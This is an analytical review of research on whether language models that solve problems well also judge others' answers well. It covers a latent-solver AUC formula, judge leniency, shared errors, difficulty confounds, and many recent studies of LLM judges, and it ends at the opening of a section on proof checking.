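# Does skill at extracting information predict skill at scrutinizing it? Evidence from AI models

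## When checking an answer amounts to solving the problem again

Suppose someone gives a model a physics question with four possible answers and asks whether the proposed answer, B, is right. Without an answer key, a marking scheme or any working to read, the model has little to rely on except its knowledge of physics. It works out its own answer, compares it with B, and approves or rejects B accordingly. If checking without a reference generally works this way, it takes the same skill as solving the problem, and a model that solves more problems will also catch more mistakes. This is the best theoretical case for transfer, and it can be expressed algebraically.

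### The latent-solver model

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, describe the checker as a latent solver, meaning that it solves the problem out of sight on the way to its verdict. Their model has three assumptions:

- The checker forms its own solution independently of the candidate answer, and this solution is right with probability c, the checker's competence.
- When the checker's solution is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the k − 1 wrong answers, where k is the number of possible answers.
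- The verdict depends on agreement alone. The checker accepts a candidate answer that matches its own solution and rejects any other.

The checker accepts a correct candidate answer exactly when its own solution is also correct, which happens with probability c. It accepts a wrong candidate answer only when it makes the same mistake. The checker is wrong with probability 1 − c, and its wrong answer is one of k − 1 possibilities, so it matches the candidate's with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1).

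AUC is the probability that a checker scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A checker that only accepts or rejects produces many ties, and for such a checker the definition reduces to

AUC = ½ × (1 + share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted),

which is also its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Putting in the two rates gives

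AUC = ½ × (1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)) = ½ + (ck − 1)/(2(k − 1)).

A checker that solves 70% of four-option questions (c = 0.7, k = 4) accepts 70% of right answers and 0.3/3 = 10% of wrong ones, which gives an AUC of 0.80. Its detection rate, the share of wrong answers that it rejects, is 90%. That is higher than its competence because, when it gets a question wrong, it usually picks a different wrong answer from the generator's. It then rejects the generator's answer, but only because that answer doesn't match its own wrong one. The same mistakes make it reject right answers, so its false alarm rate, the share of right answers that it rejects, is 30%.

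The number of possible answers matters as much as the checker's skill. On yes-or-no questions, the same checker has an AUC of only 0.70, because when the generator is wrong and the checker also makes a mistake, both must have given the same answer. In free text, two independent mistakes almost never match, so the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers goes to zero. The AUC then approaches (1 + c)/2, which is 0.85 for this checker.

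### Shared mistakes and easy approval

The second assumption is the doubtful one. Models that learned from much the same data tend to fall for the same wrong answers; in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), for instance, language models repeated another judge's wrong verdicts about twice as often as independence would predict. Chen and colleagues therefore also give a version in which the rate of endorsing wrong answers, here called r, can take any value:

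AUC = (1 + c − r)/2.

With c = 0.7 and r = 0.1, the result is 0.80, as before. With r = 0.5, it falls to 0.60, and most of the benefit of competence is lost. A checker that judges purely by agreement can endorse half of all wrong answers only if it fails at least half of the questions that the generator failed, so c must then mean its competence on the questions the generator got right. Alternatively, the checker may approve answers because they read well, without solving anything.

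Endorsement rates of this size occur in practice. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), language models graded 4,530 answers to questions about perovskite solar cells, of which only 20.4% were right. Without a reference, the small open model Qwen3-8B accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers and 62.1% of all answers, which implies that it accepted about 78% of the right ones. Its balanced accuracy was therefore roughly 60%, very close to the example above. Claude Opus erred in the opposite direction, rejecting 30.7% of the right answers because it could not confirm statistics about the underlying collection of papers.

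Here Opus behaves much like a latent solver, which rejects answers it cannot reproduce. Qwen3-8B probably does not, since it approved more than half of the wrong answers to quantitative questions and is unlikely to have made the generator's mistake independently on all of them. Much of its approval must therefore be leniency, which violates the third assumption. *SLMJury* (2026) also suggests leniency, since 60–65% of errors among its three best small judges were acceptances of wrong answers. A checker that scored free-text answers strictly by agreement would err almost entirely by rejecting right answers.

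In the formula with r, a checker beats chance only if c exceeds r. If shared mistakes are at least as common as evenly scattered ones would be, then r is at least (1 − c)/(k − 1), and c can exceed that only when it exceeds 1/k, the score expected from guessing. Competence above 1/k is therefore necessary but not sufficient. A checker that solves 40% of four-option questions exceeds the required 25%, and with evenly scattered mistakes it would have an AUC of 0.60. If it instead endorses 45% of the wrong answers, its AUC is 0.475, slightly worse than chance. Random noise in the scores also pulls AUC towards 0.5, though never past it. Because of shared mistakes and noise, Chen and colleagues treat their formula as a ceiling and do not expect measurements to match it.

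### How difficulty flatters a checker

Measured AUC can also be too high, because a checker can score well without reading the answers. Suppose half of the questions in a test are easy and the generator gets 90% of them right, while the other half are hard and it gets 30% right. A checker that looks only at the question, and scores every answer to an easy question above every answer to a hard one, cannot tell a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. Its AUC is still about 0.81, because three quarters of the right answers come from easy questions and seven eighths of the wrong ones come from hard questions.

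The remedy is to compare right answers only with wrong answers to the same question. This cancels out any part of the score that depends on the question alone. The comparison requires several attempts at each question, some right and some wrong, which many datasets do not have.

### What the measurements show

Chen and colleagues tested the ceiling using answers that Claude Haiku gave while an optimizer was rewriting Haiku's instructions. Checkers scored these answers, but the scores did not affect which instructions the optimizer kept, so the checkers' preferences could not distort the sample. The team measured each checker's competence separately by having it answer the questions without seeing the correct answers. A run that ended without an answer counted as a failure.

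The three tasks were five-option questions in research mathematics (210 answers, 87 correct), factual questions answered in free text (360 answers, 223 correct), and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options (198 answers, 141 correct).

| Task | Checker | Competence | Ceiling | Observed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Claude Sonnet | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 |
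| Factual questions | Claude Sonnet | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual questions | Claude Haiku | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Claude Sonnet | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 (pooled) |
| GPQA-Diamond | Claude Haiku | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 (pooled) |

The clearest result is in the mathematics row, where Sonnet solved barely more than the 20% expected from guessing and its scores did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On factual questions, correcting for difficulty lowered Sonnet's AUC from 0.855 with all questions pooled to 0.735 within questions. Haiku solved more of the factual questions than Sonnet but was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Haiku was scoring answers written by its own model, where one would expect r to be high, but the experiment does not isolate this as the cause.

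One result, Haiku's AUC on GPQA-Diamond, is 0.10 above the ceiling. The generator answered each question only once in this task, so Chen and colleagues could not correct for difficulty. They suggest that difficulty inflated the figure, or that Haiku solves a question better when it can see a candidate's reasoning than when it works alone. The first explanation is weak by their own formula for the inflation. With four options and a generator that is right 71% of the time, shared difficulty can add only about 0.03, unless the scores also follow difficulty directly, as in the example above. The second explanation matters more for the theory, because a checker that learns from the work it is reading is no longer solving the question independently.

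Four more checkers, from other developers, showed broadly the same pattern. On mathematics they solved 8–21% of the questions and had AUCs between 0.31 and 0.57; on factual questions they solved 33–80% and had AUCs between 0.67 and 0.80. DeepSeek-V4-flash shows the contrast within one model. It solved 73% of GPQA-Diamond with an AUC of 0.76, but 8% of the mathematics questions with an AUC of 0.31. The 8% is a lower bound because the model failed to finish three quarters of the mathematics questions. Scoring above the 25% floor does not guarantee that a model can check answers well, since MiMo-7B solved 42% of GPQA-Diamond but had an AUC of 0.47.

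These extra figures pool all questions, and two of the small checkers exceed the free-text ceiling on factual questions. DeepSeek-8B, for example, had an AUC of 0.75, although its competence of 35% puts the ceiling at 0.675. In the main analysis, difficulty accounted for 0.12 to 0.19 on that task, which is enough to explain the excess. Still, these data support the link between competence and scrutiny more firmly than they support the exact formula.

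Applying the formula also requires an accurate value of c, and published benchmark scores tend to be too high. Sonnet's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 84.0% over the questions it answered but 62.6% over all of them, because reasoning models tend to run out of budget on the questions they cannot solve. On a comparable set of questions that the model had probably been less exposed to, its accuracy was 54.7%.

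In a small follow-up, Chen and colleagues let the checkers decide which instructions to keep. On mathematics, over two runs, the system's final score was 0.238 when a checker with an AUC of 0.425 made the decisions, against 0.350 when a random rule did. Two runs are few, but a checker whose verdicts are worse than chance would be expected to do worse than a random rule.

### Failing on the questions one cannot answer

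Averages by task leave room for other explanations, since research mathematics differs from factual questions in many ways. If checkers solve the problem again, the link between solving and checking should also appear question by question. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) looked for this link in *No Free Labels*. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full answers, and the team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six language models answered all 200 questions, human experts marked the 1,200 responses, and five of the models then marked responses too. The team measured the checkers' agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

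All five models were worse at checking responses to questions they had answered wrongly themselves, both when picking the right response from a pair and when marking a single response. In the pair task, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on questions it had got wrong, while Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 0.67 to −0.08. In the single-response task, GPT-4o fell from 0.46 to 0.16.

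With an expert's solution in the prompt, GPT-4o's agreement on the questions it had failed rose from 0.30 with no reference to 0.83 on the same responses. Its low agreement therefore came from lacking the answer, rather than from some other difficulty in judging responses to hard questions. When the prompt contained GPT-4o's own solution instead, agreement fell from 0.30 to 0.16, as expected under the latent-solver model. Four of the five checkers did slightly better on failed pairs with no reference than with their own wrong solution, and the fifth did equally badly both ways. The margins of error are wide, but a checker with no reference seems to use something besides its own solution.

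Those models all date from 2024. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found a similar link in newer models, but they measured skill at repairing answers instead of skill at answering. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors, such as a swapped name or a reversed condition in code, in answers to 500 hard prompts. Gemini 3 Flash and a small model, Qwen3-8B, then each tried to repair the answers, with and without a comment explaining the problem. To test scrutiny, the team kept only the cases where Qwen3-8B succeeded with the comment and failed without it, so each case gave a pair of answers, one repaired and one not.

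As the checker, Gemini 3 Flash chose the repaired answer in 87.7% of cases where it had repaired the error unaided and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed the comment. Both answers in each pair came from Qwen3-8B, so Gemini's success or failure at repair could not have changed the answers it was judging. The labels are less reliable than the design because another model decided which repairs had worked, though its decisions on the planted errors matched human annotators' well (a kappa of 0.81).

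A success rate of 72.2% is also much better than guessing. Don-Yehiya and colleagues report an even easier comparison, between an original answer and its corrupted copy, in which the judge chose the original 96.6–99.4% of the time. When two texts differ in one line, the reader can see where to look, and deciding which version of that line makes sense takes less work than writing the answer.

### Why checking can be cheaper than solving

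Many problems are far harder to solve than to check, which is the main argument for the opposing case. A checker can be useful on such problems even when it couldn't solve them itself. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku, where the solver tries many candidates against the constraints, while the checker only reads the rows, columns and boxes. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the more extreme example of factorisation. Multiplying two 1,000-digit primes to confirm an answer takes a split second, but finding the primes from their product is practically impossible.

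In all these problems, the answer contains everything needed to confirm it. Graph colouring shows how large the difference between solving and checking can be. The task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. *BeyondBench* (2025) explains that a checker goes through the connections once, so its work grows in proportion to the size of the network, while the number of possible colourings grows exponentially. For 28 points and three colours, there are about 23 trillion colourings to search and at most 378 connections to check.

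The Jacobian conjecture states that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever a certain determinant, built from its derivatives, is a nonzero constant. The question had been open for decades when work by the AI system Claude Fable led to a counterexample in three dimensions in July 2026. Checking the counterexample does not require the ability to find it. Baez (2026) explained that one computes the determinant, finds that it is −2 everywhere, and then confirms that the map sends three different points to the same place, so it cannot have an inverse. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) did this check in the proof assistant Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

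Even when an answer is not a certificate, a checker may be able to test parts of it separately. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model underestimates the checker in such cases, and give units, boundary conditions and single steps of a supplied proof as examples. Similarly, Jan Leike says in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that once someone has pointed out a possible bug in code, deciding whether it is real takes much less effort than finding it would have.

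Local checks of this kind are better at showing that an answer is wrong than that it is right, because one false step invalidates a derivation, while confirming one step gives little evidence about the others. In the formula, these checks lower r and leave c unchanged. If a checker with c = 0.7 and r = 0.5 used local checks to catch three fifths of the wrong answers it would otherwise have endorsed, r would fall to 0.2 and its AUC would rise from 0.60 to 0.75, without any improvement in its ability to solve the problems.

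### How far the analogy with P and NP goes

People often cite complexity theory to support the general claim that checking is easier than solving. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, in a technical sense, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two differ. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) offers this as a possible reason why language models often verify responses better than they generate them. Finding a model's most likely response to a prompt can be intractable in the worst case, while computing the likelihood of a given response is easy. However, a model can assign a high likelihood to a false answer, so computing the likelihood doesn't establish that the answer is correct.

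NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, so examples taken from it cannot show that checking is quick in general. A bare answer such as "The answer is B" comes with no certificate to verify, so checking it can mean solving the problem again. For some tasks, checking is harder than producing the work. Any beginner can write a program that halts, but no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts. The generator can stay among the cases that are easy to get right, while the checker has to deal with whatever it receives. One reply is that the checker may refuse work it cannot follow and ask for something clearer. That is sensible where the generator can comply, but it means rejecting some correct work.

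A certificate may also answer only part of the question. Checking each connection in a network shows that a colouring is valid, but not that it uses the fewest possible colours. To check that, the procedure in *BeyondBench* relies on already knowing the smallest possible number. Similarly, a short test can show that a program handles the tested inputs, but not that it does what its users need.

People often recognise a name that they could not recall, a looser comparison from psychology that *The Future of Facts* (2026) mentions alongside P and NP. If models do something similar, a checker will be more competent when it can see a candidate answer than when it has to produce one alone. This would fit Haiku's result on GPQA-Diamond. However, this explanation is a claim about how a particular model stores what it has learned, so calculations about search neither support nor refute it.

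### Which account applies

Which of the two accounts applies depends mostly on what the checker is given. Chen and colleagues built their model for questions with one right answer, where the checker sees only the proposed answer, with no source, working or key. In that case, the checker's competence limits how well it can judge. If the checker also has a correct reference, it can compare the answer against that. Krumdick and colleagues found that the small Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better with an expert's reference than GPT-4o could without one.

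Giving a checker the source document has a similar effect. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave three checkers, whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold, a set of claims that were supposed to follow from documents. Balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7% without the documents and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them, so the worst checker with the documents beat the best one without them by about 19 points. In one of the paper's examples, from another dataset, an assistant had answered that its passages gave no way to determine the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A checker that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs, and knowing more about building costs would not have told it what the passages contained. When it was shown the passages, it pointed to the price range in the first one.

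A checker's performance also depends on the question it is asked. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three models assessed explanations of why a system had denied a request. When they rated whether the stated reasons were correct, their ratings hardly separated explanations that would lead to a successful request from the rest, with AUCs of 0.56 to 0.62. When they rated whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request allowed, the AUCs were 0.97, 0.92 and 0.67. Part of the gain comes from asking directly about the outcome being measured. But the correctness ratings also barely tracked how faithful the reasons were. The spread from 0.67 to 0.97 suggests that even a narrow question takes some ability to answer.

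Real checking jobs often mix the two situations, with a few steps that anyone could test and a conclusion that only a checker able to solve the problem could confirm. The balance also depends on how hard the problem is for the checker. A system can adjust for this case by case, as the procedure in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) does. It accepts a verdict based on the checker's own knowledge only when the checker is confident. Otherwise, the checker can look for outside evidence or give no verdict.

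## How the link varies with difficulty and with the source of the errors

If checkers often solve the problem again, how much solving skill helps them should depend on how hard the problem is. It should also depend on which model made the mistakes, since a slip in arithmetic is easier to notice than a wrong premise. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated these influences in a controlled comparison. GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters each checked answers from all 15 models.

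### How the comparison worked

The 4,444 problems came from 12 benchmarks. Eight covered mathematics, from school word problems to olympiad questions. One had multiple-choice questions on college-level knowledge with ten options each, and three had reasoning questions, mostly with three or four options.

Each model attempted every problem 64 times. A model's solving rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that ended in the right answer, and the problem's difficulty is the average solving rate over all 15 models. A problem solved in 25% of attempts therefore counts as hard, and one solved in 95% counts as easy.

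To test checking, the team drew eight of each generator's responses to each problem, four right and four wrong where possible. The checker was given the problem and the full response, but no reference answer. It wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict of correct or incorrect. Because the response included the generator's working, the checker could look for faulty steps as well as compare final answers. However, the labels depended only on the final answer, so a response that reached the right answer by bad reasoning counted as right.

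### Right answers to hard problems

As problems became easier, checkers accepted more of the right answers in all three subject areas and every model family, but the detection rate showed no consistent trend. The latent-solver model predicts roughly this pattern for free-text answers, because a checker that fails to solve the problem rejects right and wrong answers alike.

One of the team's examples shows this. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the problem is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which share a colour, and the contents match only if he returns one of those two, so the answer is 1/3. The small model Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly. GPT-4o, as the checker, treated the problem as if Bob had to return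 the exact ball Alice had given him, calculated 1/5, and rejected the answer.

To see how common this was, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's reasoning in cases where GPT-4o had rejected a right answer. On hard problems, GPT-4.1-mini found a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution in 39.1% of these cases. Such mistakes therefore don't explain most of the wrong rejections, unless GPT-4.1-mini overlooked many of them.

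On the hard reasoning questions, balanced accuracy fell below the 50% that guessing would give. Re-solving can produce below-chance scores when there are few options. Suppose a checker always gets a three-option question wrong. It rejects every right answer, and its wrong answer matches the generator's wrong answer half the time, so it catches only half of the errors. Its balanced accuracy is 25%. With ten options, it would catch eight ninths of the errors and reach about 44%, and with free text it would come close to 50%.

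### Errors from stronger generators

The detection rate depended much more on the generator. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all checkers caught a smaller share of the wrong solutions by stronger generators, in all three subject areas. Differences in problem difficulty do not explain this, because the team compared generators only on problems that all of them had got wrong at least once.

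They attribute this to weaker models making more visible mistakes. GPT-4.1-mini searched the wrong responses for contradictions, elementary mathematical errors and missing final answers. These surface faults were less common in wrong responses from stronger generators, which were more often coherent arguments from a false starting point. A checker can catch that kind of error only by questioning the starting point.

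Two responses to one problem illustrate the difference. Two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both numbers are odd (25 of the 36 combinations) or if both people pick 2 (one combination), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then counted the odd sums with the even ones and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B spotted the contradiction and gave the right answer. GPT-4o missed the case where both people pick 2 and answered 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B repeated the error and approved that solution.

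Zhou and colleagues treat this as an example of a checker that can solve a problem but still misses another model's error. The example is a little weaker than that, because Llama's response had already laid out the right cases. Qwen2.5-72B only had to add up two of them, and it may not have found the forgotten case on its own. Either way, the checker's apparent competence depended on what it was reading, contrary to the latent-solver model.

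Two things may exaggerate the fall from 68% to 17%. First, benchmarks contain some wrong answer keys, and a strong model that disagrees with the key is more likely to be right than a weak model that does, so some of the "errors" that checkers missed may have been correct answers. Second, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, so they may make some of the same errors.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models check answers differently when the answers are their own, come from other models in their family, or come from other families. The study covered 37 models and nine benchmarks. Among the 21 models that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, better solvers were generally more accurate checkers. But they also wrongly accepted more of the incorrect answers that they or models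 in their family had written, and slightly fewer of those from other families.

These two findings are compatible because accuracy overstates how well a strong model checks its own work. If 90% of its answers are right, it can score 90% by approving all of them. Lu and colleagues therefore also calculated a "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. A checker that approves everything has a gain of zero. The gain was smallest, and did not grow with solving skill, when models checked their own answers. It was largest when they checked answers from other model families.

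They suggest that newer models gain little from checking their own answers because these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those by the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If they are right, Qwen3 has usually already missed any error left in its finished answer during an earlier check, and is unlikely to catch it on a second.

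### Where solving skill predicts checking skill

In the data from Zhou and colleagues, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with solving rate when both were averaged over all problems, though the trend was less regular for the reasoning questions. The average combines three different patterns. The table gives approximate values for mathematics problems.

| Average solving rate of all models | Checker | Its own solving rate | Its balanced accuracy |
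|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% (hard) | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| 20–30% (hard) | Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| 40–50% (medium) | A weaker solver | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 40–50% (medium) | Qwen3-32B | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 90–100% (easy) | Qwen2.5-7B | nearly 1 | about 0.1 apart from Qwen3-32B |
| 90–100% (easy) | Qwen3-32B | nearly 1 | about 0.1 apart from Qwen2.5-7B |

On medium problems, solving skill was a good predictor, with correlations above 0.9, but the effect was small. In the table, 30 more points of solving skill go with only 5 more points of balanced accuracy.

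On easy problems, almost every model solves almost everything, so solving rates barely predict how well a model checks. Models still differ as checkers, perhaps in how well they spot the subtler errors that strong generators make.

The results for hard problems are more puzzling. In mathematics, balanced accuracy rose at first and then levelled off at around 0.65 to 0.7, while in the other two subject areas it hardly rose at all. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a checker's verdicts on hard problems become reliable only above some threshold of solving skill, which none of their models reached. This is an extrapolation, since the data include no models above the threshold. It also does not explain why Qwen3-32B was no better than Qwen2.5-72B. By the latent-solver formula for free text, Qwen2.5-72B's solving rate of 0.4 allows a balanced accuracy of at most 0.70, and Qwen3-32B's rate of 0.6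 allows at most 0.80. Qwen2.5-72B was already at its ceiling but Qwen3-32B was well below its own, so something other than solving skill limited Qwen3-32B.

These patterns affect how much a better checker helps. The team used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to filter out wrong mathematics solutions, then compared the solving rate among the accepted responses with the original rate. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and when the generator was strong. This was because neither checker helped much in these situations, improving the solving rate by about 10 points at most. On reasoning questions answered by the strongest generator, both checkers missed more than half of the errors, and GPT-4o missed more than Qwen2.5-7B.

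Filtering helped weaker generators more. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points before GPT-4o filtered their responses and by 2.5 points afterwards.

### Weak correlations in self-evaluation

Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a very different conclusion in *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*, an expanded version of a 2025 workshop paper. They had eleven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters write two solutions to each problem, one conventional and one "creative", and choose the better one. Three larger models, which had the correct final answer, then voted on which solution was better. The team compared how often each model solved the problems on a topic with how often its choices on that topic matched the vote.

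The correlations were 0.08 on Math-360, a set of 360 new mathematics problems; 0.19 on the MATH-500 benchmark; 0.19 on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge; and 0.15 on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit popular misconceptions. Woo and colleagues infer that self-evaluation is a separate skill, largely independent of problem solving. They note, for example, that Llama-3.1-8B solved 63.9% of Math-360 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 89.6%, yet Llama's choices matched the vote slightly more often (60.6% against 58.1%).

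These choices probably do not measure scrutiny. Seven of the eleven models solved about 90% or more of Math-360. If a model's two attempts were independent and each had a 90% chance of being right, both would be right 81% of the time, and only 18% of pairs would contain one right and one wrong solution. So in most pairs, the model and the panel were choosing between two right solutions on grounds such as clarity. Being able to solve the problem is not enough to make that choice. The correlation was also weakest on Math-360.

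Each model also judged only its own solutions, so the checker and the generator changed together, and better solvers had to find errors that were harder to spot. Given what Zhou's team found about strong generators, this would probably weaken the correlation even if solving skill greatly helped models find a fixed set of errors.

The panel's three members agreed unanimously on 53–75% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random votes. On Math-360, the average correlation between a model's choices and a single panel member's verdicts was 0.18 when that member was Amazon Nova Premier and −0.09 when it was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so whether the models looked slightly good or slightly bad at judging depended on which member they were compared with.

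Still, noise in the panel's judgments does not explain everything. Woo and colleagues repeated part of the analysis using only pairs on which the panel was unanimous, with two larger models included. The models still disagreed with the panel in 38% of the choices they had made with at least 90% confidence. They seem to have been poor at choosing between their own solutions, which leaves little real variation in that ability for solving skill to predict.

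### What noise and a narrow range do to a correlation

The effect of noise can be calculated. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variation that reflects real differences rather than chance. If two quantities have a true correlation, noise in the measurements shrinks it according to

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

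This effect, called attenuation, matters here because each topic in TruthfulQA and CommonsenseQA had only 24 questions. When a model's true rate of agreement with the panel is near 50%, an estimate from 24 choices has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Suppose the true rates vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. Real differences contribute 25 to the variance and chance contributes about 104, which gives a reliability of about 0.2. Solving rates vary much more between models, so their reliability might be 0.9. A true correlation of 0.8 would then appear as 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.2) = 0.34.

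That is a severe reduction, but the measured correlations for TruthfulQA and CommonsenseQA are lower still. Under the same assumptions, they would correspond to true correlations of about 0.35 and 0.44. Noise of this size would therefore make a moderate link look negligible, but would not hide a very strong one.

Averaging over topics gives each model a less noisy score. The accuracies that Woo and colleagues publish for each model yield the following correlations:

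| Problem set | Across models and topics | Across the eleven model averages |
|---|---|---|
| Math-360 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| MATH-500 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.15 | 0.67 |

All four are higher. Averaging reduces noise, but it also removes differences between topics, which may be part of the reason. Eleven models are too few for precise estimates. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.91 for TruthfulQA and from −0.47 to 0.70 for Math-360. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that the two skills are independent, but they do not establish a strong link.

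A correlation also shrinks when the models in a sample are too alike. If solving and checking correlate at 0.8 among models of all abilities, the correlation falls to about 0.55 in a group with half the spread in solving skill, even though each extra point of solving skill still goes with the same gain in checking. This probably helps explain why solving rates predict so little on easy problems. It applies less to the eleven small models than their similar sizes suggest, since they solved between 36% and 87% of MATH-500. Their rates of agreement with the panel had a narrower range, from 41% to 65% across the four problem sets.

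### Comparisons of many judges

The models in these three studies are now well behind the best ones. Lu's team tested no model larger than 72 billion parameters, and the weak correlations come from models about a tenth of that size. Zhou and colleagues repeated their first two analyses in mathematics with the larger Qwen3-235B, and again found that checkers accept more right answers on easier problems and miss more errors by stronger generators. Two Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which reason at length before giving a verdict, showed the same two patterns, but their detection rates also improved on easier problems. This study measures difficulty relative to the models tested, so similar patterns may well appear in newer models on harder problems. Benchmarks that were medium difficulty for GPT-4o would now mostly count as easy.

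Larger surveys from 2026 include newer models, but they measure only how well the models judge, not how well they solve problems. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 models from nine providers. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences between chatbot answers, the models' agreement with the labels (Cohen's kappa) ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51. On JudgeBench, where the labels reflect objective correctness, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A study that looked for transfer on MT-Bench alone would find little, because the judges' scores there hardly differ.

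The JudgeBench results fit the idea that general progress makes models better at checking correctness. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a kappa of 0.31, while Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, had 0.88. Not all recent models did well, though, as GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, reached only 0.37.

Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, asked more directly what good judges have in common. They instructed customer-service agents to perform well, acceptably or badly on one of three criteria: friendliness, clarity or resolving the customer's problem. This produced 1,000 pairs of conversations, with one conversation in each pair intended to be better. In a sample of the pairs that passed the team's automatic filters, a majority of human annotators agreed with the intended order for 84.6% of pairs. Twenty-five models scored every conversation separately, and a model was right about a pair if it gave the better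 conversation a higher score. Accuracy ranged from 36.8% for Qwen3-4B to 85.1% for Claude Opus 5.

| Property of the judge | Rank correlation with accuracy | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs given equal scores | −0.95 | Yes |
| Number of distinct scores used | +0.80 | Yes |
| Average score given (leniency) | −0.73 | Yes |
| Total parameters (15 models) | +0.73 | Yes |
| Active parameters (15 models) | +0.52 | No |
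| Reasons by default | +0.40 | No |
| Release date | +0.36 | No |

The strongest predictor is partly built into the measure, because Chang and colleagues counted every tie as an error. Qwen3-4B gave equal scores to 56.9% of pairs. When it gave different scores, it was right about 85% of the time, compared with 89% for Claude Opus 5. The pairs Qwen3-4B separated were probably easier, so this comparison understates the gap between the models. If a tie counts as half right, as it does in AUC, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rises to about 65% and Claude Opus 5's to 87%, which reduces the gap from 48 points to 22. Much of the apparent difference in judgment therefore came from how finely the models used the scale.

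The study did not test task competence as a predictor, and model size is a crude substitute for it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 67.0%, while Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, scored 70.0%. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports a similar example from 11,765 pairs of responses. Muse-Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, was right 69.2% of the time, while two Llama 4 models with 109 billion and 400 billion parameters were right 66.9% and 67.5% of the time.

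Specialisation can also weaken the link between the two skills. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that several models with at least 32 billion parameters, and a few smaller ones, agreed well with human judgments on basic quality and security tasks, but that specialised models were unsuitable as general judges. Even within its speciality, a model may be much better at solving problems than at judging answers. Among the eleven small models on MATH-500, the mathematics specialist Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had the third-highest solving rate (79.2%) but the lowest agreement with the panel (52.4%). Its general-purpose counterpart solved 70.6% of the problems and agreed with the panel 56.2% of the time, although a four-point difference in agreement is small for data this noisy.

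## Writing and checking mathematical proofs

Most of the comparisons so far labelled a response by its final answer. A proof is a harder test of scrutiny because the checker has to judge the argument itself, and one false step can invalidate an otherwise sound argument. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time writes a 30-step proof without error only about 55% of the time. Likewise, a checker that wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps rejects about 45% of valid 30-step proofs, so it cannot become reliable simply by objecting more often.

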